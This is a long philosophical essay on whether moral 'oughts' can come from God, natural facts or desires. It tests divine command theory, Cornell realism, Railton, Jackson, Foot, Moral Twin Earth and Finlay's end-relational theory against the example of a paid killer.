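Suppose the shooting was wrong only because God forbade it. Then if God had said nothing, the killer would have done no wrong, although the woman would have felt the same fear and still died. If God had commanded the shooting, the killer would have had a duty to carry it out. The theist also couldn't say that God forbade the shooting because he saw it was wrong, since on this view it wasn't wrong until he forbade it.

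The theist might answer that God forbade the shooting because it would terrify and kill someone who wanted to live. That would make the command reasonable, but the theist would then have to explain why those facts couldn't have made the shooting wrong without a command.

### Goodness as likeness to God

The American philosopher Robert Adams developed the best-known reply in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), and Craig defends a version of it. Adams proposed that God *is* the Good, that other things are good because they resemble God in the right way, and that duties are the commands of a loving God. Wielenberg explains that Adams modelled this on the discovery that water is H2O. People used the word "water" competently before they knew any chemistry, and they can likewise use the word "good" competently without believing in God.

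On this theory, the killing was bad because it was contrary to God's loving and merciful nature, and wrong because God forbade it. God's commands express that nature, so they are not arbitrary, and a loving God could never have commanded the shooting. In Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 20)* (2023), Craig says that asking what our duties would be if God commanded child abuse is like asking about the area of a square circle.

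But the dilemma also applies to God's nature. Is mercy good because God is merciful, or is God good partly because he is merciful? Lambert reports that the philosopher Wesley Morriston sees no reason to prefer the first answer. If mercy is good in itself, merciful people are good whether or not they resemble God. Michael Huemer objects that, on Craig's theory, hatefulness would be good if God's nature were hateful.

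Craig can reply that God could not have been hateful. But the objection is about whether God's nature explains goodness, and imagining something impossible can still help us answer that. When most of us imagine a hateful creator, we conclude that he would not be good, rather than that hatred would be good. This suggests that we judge God by a standard of goodness we already have. Adams's defenders can say that the thought experiment reveals only our concept of goodness, just as imagining water without hydrogen reveals only our concept of water. That is a reasonable defence of the possibility that goodness is likeness to God, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that it is.

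Craig also compares God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. The bar was itself the standard of length, so it did not have to meet an independent one. But a bar of a different length would have served just as well, and we do not think the same is true of a cruel being as the standard of goodness. When someone asked Craig how we can know that God is good, he answered that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and worthy of worship. Wielenberg pointed out that "worthy of worship" is itself a normative notion.

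Duties raise another difficulty. Wielenberg (2012), in *An Inconsistency in Craig's Defence of the Moral Argument*, asks why God's nature should guarantee any particular command. Craig himself insists that goodness doesn't imply duty. It would be good for him to become a rich philanthropist and good to become a medical missionary in Chad, but he can't do both, so he can't have a duty to do both. Badness doesn't imply wrongness either, because sometimes every available act is bad. So the badness of the shooting doesn't by itself explain why God had to forbid it.

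A loving God would plausibly have to forbid killing strangers for money. But it is at least as plausible that killing strangers for money has to be wrong, and Craig does not let atheists assume that without explaining it.

### Unexplained moral facts or an unexplained God

Craig and Wielenberg disagreed mainly about whether God supplies the standard. They prepared for their 2018 debate at North Carolina State University by exchanging written speeches over about fourteen months. Both believe in objective moral values and duties, so they argued only about what best accounts for them.

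Wielenberg accepts what he calls basic ethical facts, such as that pain is bad in itself and that it is wrong to torture the innocent for fun. He holds that these facts could not have been otherwise and that nothing outside them explains them. Craig calls this a "shopping list" approach because he thinks it lets the atheist assume whatever moral truths he needs. Craig also asks why moral facts should necessarily accompany certain natural facts.

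Wielenberg replies that Craig's view also includes unexplained ethical facts. Most theists believe that God exists necessarily and that nothing else explains his existence. If God is the Good, then the existence of the Good is also unexplained. God's existence can't explain it, because the two are the same thing, just as the existence of H2O can't explain the existence of water. Nor does anything explain why the Good is loving and just. Some theists say that God's own nature explains why he exists, but Wielenberg answers that this leaves unexplained why God has such a remarkable nature. He thinks the existence of a perfect creator needs an explanation more than the badness of pain does.

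This reply succeeds against the claim that only atheists have to accept unexplained moral facts. Craig has sometimes conceded this, saying that the two sides stop explaining at different places. But one stopping place may still be better than the other. Adams's theory might explain many moral truths by one divine nature, while Wielenberg needs a separate axiom for each kind of basic wrong, and theorists usually prefer to assume fewer basic principles. But Adams reduces their number by adding an infinite person to the world. Lambert, who considers both views extravagant compared with naturalism, doubts that irreducible moral properties are a more extravagant addition than God.

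Craig has a stronger objection, which concerns how acts come to have moral properties. Wielenberg thinks that an act's natural features *cause* it to be right or wrong. In his opening speech, included in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part One* (2018), Craig said that physics includes no such power and called the idea "Voodoo metaphysics". Wielenberg answered that nobody can explain how a non-physical mind moves a body either, and that every account of causes eventually reaches something with no further explanation. Craig replied that we know from experience *that* minds move bodies, even if we don't know how, but we have no such experience of pain causing badness. Craig's reply seems right, but a non-naturalist can avoid the problem by denying that the relation is causal.

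Theists can also answer Street's question about how creatures shaped by natural selection could know moral facts. Craig suggests that God guided evolution so that human faculties would be reliable. If such a God exists, our knowledge that the killing was wrong is no coincidence. But people who doubt that their moral judgments are reliable can't remove the doubt by judging that God is good and so would not deceive them, because that is also a moral judgment.

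### Truth, stance-independence and authority

Adams's theory makes the paid killing both bad and wrong, but only if God exists. Someone who accepted the theory and then became convinced that there is no God could conclude that nothing is bad, but he would do better to conclude that he was mistaken about what badness is. Likewise, people who discovered that the liquid in rivers was not H2O would not decide that there had never been any water. Nearly everyone is surer that the killing was bad than that any theory of badness is right, so the comparison with water gives little support to Craig's first premise.

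Whether God makes morality stance-independent depends on whether we mean value or duty. Craig's theory makes both independent of *human* opinion, which is all he means by "objective". But a stance-independent truth holds whatever anyone wills, including God. If murder is wrong because God forbids it, our duty not to murder depends on God's stance. Heathwood therefore classes divine command theory with constructivism, but he counts the view that goodness is likeness to God as a kind of realism. A theist may not mind this dependence, because a necessarily loving God would not change his mind about murder.

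The hardest test for the theist is explaining morality's authority. Craig objects that on Wielenberg's view a person ought to do what morality recommends only *if* he wants to be moral, while a divine command binds unconditionally. But a sceptic can equally say that a person ought to do what God commands only if he wants to obey God. If Craig can reply that God's commands give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, Wielenberg can say the same about morality.

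Wielenberg also argued that if duties are commands, people who don't recognize God's commands have no duties. Craig answered with an example from the philosopher Matthew Flanagan. A man who comes to a gate with a "No trespassing" sign can see that he must not go further, even if he has no idea who put up the sign. Similarly, an unbeliever can recognize a duty through his conscience without knowing that it comes from God. This works for most unbelievers, but Wielenberg pressed the case of psychopaths, who do not grasp the authority of morality. Craig replied that many of them do know right from wrong, even if they feel no empathy. The paid killer may likewise know that murder is wrong but not see why he should refrain from it.

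God could threaten to punish the killer. If he will suffer after death for shooting the woman, he has a powerful reason not to shoot her, and he can't hope to escape God as he might escape the police. But threats can support any order. If his client threatened to kill him unless he fired, he would have a powerful reason to fire, and the shooting would be just as wrong. The threat of punishment also gives him the wrong kind of reason, since it concerns what will happen to him rather than what he is doing to her.

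Theists can offer better reasons to obey God than fear, such as the gratitude people owe him for their lives or the good sense of trusting someone who is perfectly wise and good. Wielenberg notes that Adams worked hard to provide such reasons, but argues that they inevitably rest on moral claims that God's commands don't explain. For example, a command to be grateful can't make gratitude a reason to obey commands. And if God's love for the woman gives the killer a reason to spare her, even though he cares about neither of them, it is hard to see why her own wish to live couldn't give him one too.

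## Could moral facts simply be natural facts?

The woman's terror, her wish to live and her brother's grief are all part of the natural world, and naturalists think the wrongness of shooting her is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes them as denying the gulf that some other philosophers see, and try to bridge, between ordinary facts and values.

Moral naturalists can still accept everything that logicians have proved about "is" and "ought". Russell's theorem is about which sentences entail which, and two sentences can report the same fact even when one doesn't logically entail the other.

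### Water and H2O

Water is H2O, but the inference "There is H2O in the glass, so there is water in the glass" is not valid by its logical form or by the meaning of "water". Wrongness may likewise be some natural property, even if that isn't true by definition.

This also answers Moore. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, illustrate the reply with the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to Venus. A person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus without doubting that Hesperus is Hesperus. Similarly, if we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, that shows at most that our ideas of pleasure and goodness differ, not that they refer to different properties.

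Naturalists also need to explain how a word can refer to something that its users can't define. Many borrow an answer that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Somebody calls the stuff in the river "water", other people pick up the word intending to use it for the same stuff, and the word keeps referring to that stuff whatever it turns out to be. Richard Boyd extended this to moral words, arguing that "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates how people use the word.

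The comparison with water shows only that wrongness *could* be a natural property. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because that structure explained how water behaves. It seems fair to ask naturalists which natural property wrongness is and what evidence they have.

Nicholas Sturgeon thought naturalists didn't have to restate "wrong" in other words. *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms* (Väyrynen 2021) defends him. Naturalism is a claim about what kind of fact wrongness is, and it doesn't have to include a translation of "wrong". Similarly, philosophers who think beliefs are physical states don't expect to describe a belief in the vocabulary of physics. There may also be more natural properties than any language has words for. So wrongness could be a natural property, with causes and effects like any other, even if "wrong" is the only word we ever have for it.

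This makes naturalism harder to refute. A naturalist who said only this would tell us little more about the killing than Moore did, but most naturalists have said more.

### Goodness as something like health

Boyd, Sturgeon and David Brink all studied or worked at Cornell University, so their view is called Cornell realism. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compares goodness with health. Healthy people tend to sleep well, eat well, resist infection and recover quickly. No single item is essential, but they usually occur together because each helps to sustain the others. Boyd calls this kind of property a homeostatic cluster. Medical research can show that one person is healthier than another when everyone had thought the opposite, though some comparisons of health have no answer.

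He thinks human goods form a similar cluster. People need food, medicine, love, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and education help to hold them together. An action is morally good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens the things that hold them together.

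Which goods belong in the cluster is an empirical question, and Boyd thinks that history has answered parts of it by experiment. In his view, people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies had taught them what democracy contributes to a good life. (The slaves had presumably noticed a good deal already.)

The paid killing is bad on this account because it took all of these goods from the woman. A regular trade in such killings would also destroy the trust that friendship and cooperation need. Neither fact depends on what anyone thinks of killing. But this is an account of goodness, so we need a further step to conclude that the killer ought not to have fired. Boyd takes that step from consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend on how much good an act does.

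A critic may agree that people need all these things and still ask why we should call the cluster "moral goodness". Cornell realists answer that moral properties explain what happens, as chemical properties do. Gilbert Harman denied in 1977 that moral properties do this. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) recounts his example of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber. We have to assume that a proton went through the chamber, because that best explains the trail. But Harman held that when someone sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong", the person's upbringing explains the thought, whether or not the act is wrong.

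Sturgeon replied with a test, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. By this test, Hitler's moral depravity is relevant to explaining the exterminations, because he would not have ordered them if he had not been depraved. Similarly, the paid killer would have turned the money down if he had been a decent man.

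According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon expected Harman to answer that Hitler's wants and beliefs already explain what he did. A naturalist can reply that depravity consists in having such wants and beliefs. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) offers a comparison with valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds. Physicists explained valence by the structure of the atom, and nobody concluded that valence didn't exist.

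That answers the objection that moral facts would explain nothing. It doesn't show that there are any, because Sturgeon's test assumes, for the sake of argument, that Hitler really was depraved. People who believed in witches could likewise have said that the milk would not have soured if the old woman had not been a witch.

### What a fully informed adviser would want

Railton begins with what is good for a single person, leaving morality aside. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no faults of reasoning. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself as he is, because a man with that knowledge has different needs.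 Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make this true, not the choice of his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is responding to those facts. The facts also have effects. Tad, a traveller in the same condition who happens to want clear liquids, recovers sooner. Lonnie himself buys some lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better the next day. Because clear drinks are good for him, over several such trips he gradually comes to want them whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever knowing why.

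Railton then moves from one person's good to what he calls a social point of view. Roughly, an act is right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it with full information, counting the interests of everyone affected equally. He thinks that rightness has effects too. A society that disregards a group's interests risks unrest, even if everyone in it believes the society is just, and the unrest may force the society to take those interests into account. Railton doesn't say that this always happens. Plantation slavery in the Americas, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

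By this standard the paid killing was clearly wrong, because the woman's interest in staying alive far outweighs the killer's interest in his fee. It would have been just as wrong if everybody had approved. But if enough people stood to gain from her death, the standard might permit the killing, and many would take that as proof that the standard doesn't capture wrongness. Railton grants that his argument relies on a particular moral theory.

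The killer could also accept the formula and ask why he should care about a point of view that gives his interests no special weight. Railton agrees that he could. He imagines a knave who admits that his attitude is unjust and adds, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave has misunderstood nothing. In Railton's view, a person's reasons depend on that person's ends. Moral requirements apply to the knave, but he may have no reason to obey them. Railton mentions the possible objection that his realism "may not make morality serious enough".

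### Defining "wrong" by its place in a theory

Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, accepted that logic alone doesn't yield an "ought", but he thought that moral words could have definitions in descriptive terms. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) he adapted a method that David Lewis had used to define words like "belief". It works like this:

1. Collect what people take for granted about morality. For example, killing harmless people is usually wrong, people who do wrong usually deserve blame, and people who think an act is wrong are usually reluctant to do it.
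2. Imagine that people have gone on criticising and tidying up these opinions until they need no further revision. Jackson calls the result mature folk morality.
3. Write it all out as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable. Part of the sentence would read: "Killing harmless people usually has W, people who do acts with W usually have B, and people who think an act has W are usually reluctant to do it."
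4. Find the properties that make the whole sentence true, or come close enough. Wrongness is the property in W's place.

The finished definition contains no moral words. If Jackson was right, it gives a bridge principle that is true by meaning, and semantic autonomy is false. Moore's questions would seem open only because nobody can grasp such a long definition and because folk morality hasn't matured yet.

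Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, warn against taking views like Jackson's to say that "wrong" means "on the list of acts that people call wrong". The word's role also includes its connections with blame, motives and reasons, so common opinion can be mistaken about particular acts, just as everyday ideas about physics contain mistakes.

The paid killing would surely be wrong by any morality that grew out of ours, so it has whatever property fills the role of wrongness. It is less clear that everyone's morality would mature into the same one. Anscombe and Truman's defenders might each have kept refining their opinions without ever agreeing about Hiroshima. Authority is a further difficulty, because mature folk morality may well include the claim that everyone has a reason to avoid wrongdoing. If no natural property gives everyone such a reason, then nothing fits the role perfectly, and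 we would have to decide whether the best candidate fits well enough to count as wrongness.

### Vice as a defect in a living thing

Philippa Foot had earlier denied that morality gives everyone a reason to obey it. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she tried a different approach. She and Michael Thompson pointed to how people evaluate plants and animals. An oak needs strong roots, so an oak with feeble roots is defective, whether or not anyone wants anything from it.

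Thompson pointed out that such verdicts depend on an unusual kind of general statement. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" describes how mayflies live, not what all or even most of them do, since most die too young to breed. When we combine it with a report about a particular mayfly, we can conclude that this one has missed out on something or has something wrong with it. We seem to have reached a verdict from facts about a kind of living thing, without a moral premise.

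Foot thought moral verdicts work in the same way. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is as defective as a wolf that can't hear. Human beings also depend on one another, and they couldn't live as they do without being able to trust strangers not to kill them. Because humans act for reasons, the corresponding human defect is in the will. So on Foot's view, the paid killer is defective as a human being. His indifference to the woman is part of the defect, so it doesn't excuse him. Foot also held that a person who sees no reason to spare her is reasoning badly. If Foot was right, her account passes the third test, which Railton didn't try to pass.

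Biology raises a problem for this view. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and a lion that spared them would not be a better specimen. If raiding the neighbours turned out to be as characteristic of human life as hunting in packs is of wolves, Foot's method would seem to imply that a man who refused to kill strangers was defective. Her defenders can answer that a human being's good is not the same as reproductive success, and that we know what it involves partly by living human lives. But this knowledge seems to include moral judgments, in which case we haven't started from descriptive facts alone.

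John McDowell raised another problem by imagining a wolf that becomes able to reason. It can now ask why it should help with the hunt when it could doze and eat later. Telling it that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer the question, because this wolf will be fine as long as the others cooperate. The killer can likewise ask why he should act on what human beings need. Foot would say that once someone has shown him a good reason to spare the woman, he can't sensibly demand a further reason to act on it. She would be right, but the killer denies that the needs of human beings in general give *him* a reason.

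### Several meanings of "ought"

In his blog post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests that we stop looking for a single property that each moral word refers to. Similarly, a tree that falls where nobody can hear it makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience. There is nothing left to argue about once we say which we mean.

Muehlhauser treats "ought" the same way. One person may use "he ought not to shoot her" to mean that shooting her would reduce the well-being of conscious creatures. Another may mean that it would fail Railton's test, or that it would keep the killer from getting what he wants. These are all claims about natural facts, so the gap between "is" and "ought" closes once the speaker explains what he means. If the speaker means that God forbids the shooting, Muehlhauser replies that there is no God. The same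 sentence may then be true in some senses and false in others, and Muehlhauser doesn't think there has to be a "One True Theory" that determines which sense is correct.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the word "objective" settles much. Craig calls morality objective if it doesn't depend on human opinion. Muehlhauser points out that a morality based on the preferences of Washoe the chimpanzee would also be objective by that standard.

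Muehlhauser's method is useful when two people are using "good" differently without noticing. It helps less when they understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the killer says that by "ought" he means "has accepted a fee to". In his sense he ought to fire, and a detective who objects is doing more than recommending a different use of the word. Muehlhauser partly concedes this. He says that people often don't know what they mean by "right", and that to help them we would have to decode the mental processes that make them ask. He calls that project "empathic metaethics" and leaves it largely for the future.

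Some philosophers go further and treat disputes about whether normative facts exist as disputes about which concepts to use. Suarez (2026), in *A Second‐Order Moral Twin‐Earth*, argues that this can't be right, because some positions in the dispute plainly conflict in a way that can't be restated as competing advice about which words to use.

### Moral Twin Earth

The thought experiment in Suarez's title goes back to Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". If one of them says "water is not H2O", she isn't contradicting our chemists, because she is talking about a different liquid.

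In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar story against Boyd. On Moral Twin Earth people use the word "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another. But suppose that our use of the word responds to a property that concerns the consequences of acts, while theirs responds to a property that concerns Kant's moral principles. Both planets would condemn an ordinary paid killing, so let the killer in this version plan to spend his fee on medicine that will save five lives. An Earthling says that the shooting would not be wrong, and a Twin Earthling says that it would. The argument then runs as follows:

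1. According to Boyd, "wrong" refers to the natural property that regulates people's use of it.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So the two speakers are referring to different properties.
4. So both of them may be right, and they disagree no more than people who are talking about different liquids.
5. But they obviously do disagree.
6. So Boyd's account of "wrong" is mistaken.

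Horgan and Timmons later aimed the same argument at Jackson's view, by supposing that the two planets have different folk moralities. They added that Jackson's view would leave the two peoples unable even to understand each other's moral claims. (Bart Streumer objects in a similar vein that standard forms of naturalism wrongly guarantee that normative judgments made under certain conditions are true.)

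Elliott and Isserow have a good answer to the added charge. On Jackson's account, understanding a moral theory means knowing how the properties it describes relate to one another and to the rest of the world. Anyone who can understand one such arrangement can understand a different one.

### Do the two planets disagree?

Boyd can resist the second step. Golub explains in *Normative reference as a normative question* that, for Boyd, a property regulates a word only if its influence tends to make what people say with the word more accurate over time. Since people on the two planets agree about most particular acts, the same property may be regulating both uses, and people on one planet may have the wrong theory of it.

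This won't work if the two communities agree about very little. Golub describes a society whose moral code is only about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members use "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct, as we do, but they apply it to very different acts. They might, for example, praise the paid killer for removing a stain on his client's family. Most of us would say they are badly mistaken about what is wrong, but Boyd seems to have to say they are talking about something else.

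Other naturalists use moral argument to help settle what moral words refer to. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord holds that "wrong" refers to the kind of act that the best moral theory identifies, provided that this kind regulates how people use the word. This doesn't help with the honour society, where that kind of act plainly doesn't regulate the word's use, and Sayre-McCord accepts that its members would not be talking about right and wrong as we do. Brink proposes instead that anyone who uses moral words intends to pick out whatever makes acts justifiable to other people. The honour society could have that intention and be almost completely wrong about which acts qualify. Golub thinks this is nearly enough, but it doesn't explain why the society's idea of "justifiable" is the same as ours when its members apply it so differently.

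Golub answers that two communities share a moral concept if it has the same practical role in their lives. The honour society's word means "wrong" because its members use it to decide what to do and whom to blame. The question of which natural property wrongness is then becomes a moral one, which we answer by moral argument. Golub explains the practical role by combining naturalism with a form of expressivism, a view he calls quasi-naturalism.

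This allows people to disagree about right and wrong however different their codes are. But it also makes wrongness much less like water. Golub admits that on his view people could be almost entirely ignorant of what their own moral words refer to, which is hardly possible with ordinary descriptive words. The honour society could also use his method to conclude, with equal confidence, that on every planet "wrong" refers to impurity.

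Elliott and Isserow attack the fourth step instead. They deny that people must mean the same thing by their words in order to disagree. In one of their examples, Kano says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. She then learns that in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano approves of torturing beings that Sonya wants to protect.

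They think the same can happen when people from the two planets argue. Their example is whether giving to charity is obligatory. Even if "obligatory" means something different on each planet, one speaker's claim implies that there are weighty reasons to give, and the other's implies that there are not. Similarly, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling may both speak truly about what they call "wrong" and still disagree about whether the killer has a weighty reason not to shoot.

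This is convincing as long as both planets share the idea of a weighty reason. But we can follow Eklund and imagine planets where "reason" and every other normative word differ too. Elliott and Isserow reply that if both sets of words connect to the rest of the world in similar ways but apply to different acts, the two theories will probably still conflict about something non-normative. It is hard to see what that would be. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings may each feel guilty about what they themselves call wrong, and both theories could describe this correctly. The two peoples would then agree about every natural fact and still differ over what to do.

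Boyd could accept this result. As Clarke-Doane notes, Boyd wrote that even if communities turned out to be studying different properties, each community's subject matter would still be independent of its members' beliefs. So Moral Twin Earth doesn't threaten the stance-independence of moral facts, but it raises the same doubt as "ought-twin" did about whether the facts make our word a better guide to action than theirs.

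### Are natural facts too different from "oughts"?

Many non-naturalists have a simpler objection to naturalism. Parfit thought that normative facts could no more be natural facts than rivers could be sonnets. The fact that the man ought not to have fired the bullet seems to be an entirely different kind of fact from the fact that it tore the woman's lungs.

Väyrynen replies that typical natural facts, such as facts about colour or fermentation, lack this kind of importance, but that this doesn't show that all natural facts lack it. Similarly, most mammals can't fly, but bats can. He suspects the objection is also persuasive partly because it assumes that we must be able to state a natural fact without normative words, an assumption Sturgeon gave naturalists good reason to reject.

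Väyrynen then asks what the special importance is supposed to be. Law, etiquette and a teacher's duties all involve "oughts", and nobody thinks that these are too strange to be part of the natural world. The critics must mean something stronger, perhaps that moral facts necessarily give every rational agent a reason to act. Natural facts may well be unable to do that. But Väyrynen points out that it is disputed whether moral facts do it either, so critics can't assume that they do when arguing against people who reject the idea.

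Naturalists have a more modest account of why morality matters. Nearly all human beings have reason to do what is good and avoid what is bad because of what they are like and how much they depend on one another. This reason is neither accidental nor dependent on passing whims. There might be exceptions, such as a perfectly consistent Caligula, but Väyrynen thinks such a person would be too unlike the rest of us to threaten morality's authority.

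Väyrynen also considers a more demanding "ought". When morality and self-interest conflict, a person may want a non-arbitrary answer about what he ought to do, full stop. Väyrynen suggests that this person is asking which option is near the top of whichever ranking resolves such conflicts non-arbitrarily. A naturalist can say that anyone who reaches an answer has formed a belief about that ranking, and it isn't obvious why this should involve anything non-natural. Väyrynen admits that it is an open question whether any natural ranking fits the description. But non-naturalists also have to explain how our thoughts pick out the right ranking, so he doesn't think naturalists are any worse off.

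This is a good defence against the claim that natural facts *couldn't* have authority, but it helps less with the paid killer, who may be one of the exceptions. He doesn't know his victim, he wants the money and he feels no remorse. If his reasons depend on what he would want with full information, he may still have a reason not to kill, because a better-informed version of himself might see that he would be happier as a different sort of man. But with full information he might still want to kill, and only ask for more money.

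## Can "ought" come from what people want or agree to?

Some claims about what people ought to do seem to follow easily from what they want. The killer who wants his daughter to recover ought to buy her medicine, and we can explain why without God or non-natural facts. Desire-based theorists hope to explain every "ought" in roughly this way, including the claim that people ought not to murder.

### Fischer's queen

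In 1964, the year of Searle's paper about promises, the American philosopher Max Black published an even shorter derivation in "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'". It concerns two chess champions:

- Fischer wants to checkmate Botwinnik.
- Moving his queen is the only way he can do it.
- Therefore, Fischer should move his queen.

The first premise is about Fischer's mind and the second about the position on the board. Black thought that anyone who accepts both, and is willing to say anything about what Fischer should do, has to say that he should move his queen.

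Pigden's chess "ought" comes from the rules, which require a player in check to get out of it. Black's "should" depends on what Fischer wants. No rule requires a player to checkmate his opponent when he can, and if Fischer were letting a child win, it would not be true that he should move his queen.

The argument is not valid by its logical form. It needs the bridge principle that people should do whatever is the only way to get what they want. If that principle is true because of what its words mean, semantic autonomy is false. Papineau (1999) started a paper on norms assuming that "A ought to do X" follows by meaning from "A wants Y" and "X is necessary for Y", but came to think that a naturalist has to explain even this "ought".

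According to First Things' *Ought and Is*, the name "Hume's Guillotine", for the ban on deriving "ought" from "is", seems to go back to Black. He took Hume to be saying that only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact. *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* objects that Hume's thesis was about *ethical* statements. "Fischer should move his queen" is not an ethical statement, so even if Black's argument works, it leaves open whether anyone can derive a moral "ought" in the same way.

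### What the killer should do to kill her

We can replace Fischer with the paid killer in Black's argument. The killer wants to shoot the woman, and he can do so only by stepping out of the doorway. If the argument works, it seems to follow that he should step out, but most of us would say he should go home.

One response is that Black's conclusion is short for "To checkmate Botwinnik, Fischer should move his queen." On that reading, the killer's conclusion is only "To shoot her, he should step out of the doorway." A detective could truthfully say this, but it is hardly a recommendation, and we cannot drop "to shoot her" and conclude that he should step out of the doorway.

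Several philosophers have responded instead that the "ought" covers the whole conditional, "if he aims to shoot her, he steps out of the doorway." The killer ought either to step out or to give up the aim, so it never follows that he ought to step out. But this requirement of consistency is itself an "ought" that doesn't depend on what he wants, and a desire-based theorist would have to explain where it comes from.

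Finlay defends a version of the first response in *Normativity, Necessity and Tense*. He takes "In order to avoid checkmate, Rachel must move her rook" to mean that she moves her rook in every possible continuation of the game in which she avoids checkmate. On this reading, "must" expresses the same necessity as it does in "what goes up must come down", with no additional moral or practical meaning.

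Critics say such a sentence is not really normative. Finlay answers that it sounds normative to practically everyone, including philosophers who think nobody could define a normative word in non-normative terms. A harder objection is that "If Rachel avoids checkmate, two plus two must equal four" also states a necessity but doesn't sound like a requirement on anyone. Finlay replies that the order of events matters too, which is why tense can change how a sentence sounds. "Richard III had to slay his nephews" sounds like a requirement, whereas "Richard III has to have slain his nephews" sounds like a detective's inference.

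*Oughts and Ends*, also by Finlay, extends the account to "ought", which is weaker than "must". He starts with predictions, where "It ought to rain tomorrow" means that rain is likelier than the alternatives. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means, roughly, that if Max does evade arrest, he will most likely have done it by mingling with the crowd. According to *Confusion of Tongues*, a review of Finlay's 2014 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, "good" similarly means something like having properties that help bring about whatever end the speakers have in mind.

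The end need not belong to the person the sentence is about. Finlay points out that we can say consumers will have to become more confident if the economy is to recover, without suggesting that the economy wants anything. So "he ought not to shoot her" can be true relative to the end of keeping people safe, even though the killer does not care about their safety.

If moral claims are about ends, it is strange that people seldom mention those ends. Another review of *Confusion of Tongues* illustrates Finlay's explanation with a bystander who tells someone kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." The sentence only describes how the machine works, but the bystander is using it to recommend logging in. People making moral claims go further and leave out the end, as if everyone had to share it. On Finlay's view, the unconditional "ought" is a rhetorical use of the ordinary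 one.

This gives us a true claim about the killer that anyone could check. But it is just as true that he ought to fire, relative to the client's end. We still want to know which end should guide him. Finlay argues in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it* that we cannot in general drop the end and keep the "ought". Daan Evers argues in *The End‐Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons* that Finlay's theory cannot explain why "he ought to do it" seems to entail that, on balance, the reasons favour his doing it. For example, stepping out of the doorway is the best way for the killer to shoot her, but that by itself does not seem to give him any reason to do it.

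### Reasons and motives

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has.

In Williams's view, wanting to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. In his best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he thinks is gin. He has no reason to drink it, because he would stop wanting to if he knew what it was. A person can also have reasons he hasn't noticed. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as motives, along with ordinary desires, and he thought that imagination was part of deliberation. If the killer imagined what his own daughter's death would do to him, he might no longer want to go through with the killing.

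But suppose nothing in him would lead him to spare the woman, however well he deliberated. Williams held that the man would then have no reason to spare her. He argued that a reason for someone to act must be one he could act on, and that if he did, it would help explain his action. A consideration that connects with none of his motives could never explain anything he does. Someone who insists that the man still has a reason must mean that he would be moved if he were rational, but Williams saw no motive from which his deliberation could start.

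We can still call the killer cruel and wish he were different. Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. He accepted that we can say many harsh things about this man, and denied only that the man must have a reason to be nicer. Williams suspected that people who say he has such a reason are bluffing.

Realists can answer that a man who cannot follow a proof is missing something, even if no amount of thinking would help him follow it. The killer might likewise be unable to appreciate a good reason. I think this shows that Williams's argument is not conclusive, because a reason could be one that a *better* person would act on. Still, the man may already accept the proof's premises, and it is harder to say what the killer already accepts that should lead him to put down the gun.

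### Duty and etiquette

Philippa Foot reached a similar conclusion in 1972, long before she wrote *Natural Goodness*. Kant had held that moral requirements are categorical. Foot's "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" pointed out that rules of etiquette are categorical too, in the sense that they apply even to people who don't care about them. The rule that a third-person invitation should be answered in the third person still applies to a man who thinks it silly, but hardly anybody thinks the rule gives him a reason to comply.

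So "he ought not to shoot her" doesn't have authority over a killer just because it still applies to him when he does not care. Those who think it has that authority have to show that morality has something etiquette lacks. They often say that an immoral man is irrational. Foot replied that irrational people typically defeat their own purposes, and the killer does not, so he may be a villain without being inconsistent. She suspected that the special force people sense in the moral "ought" is partly a feeling that comes from how adults teach it to children.

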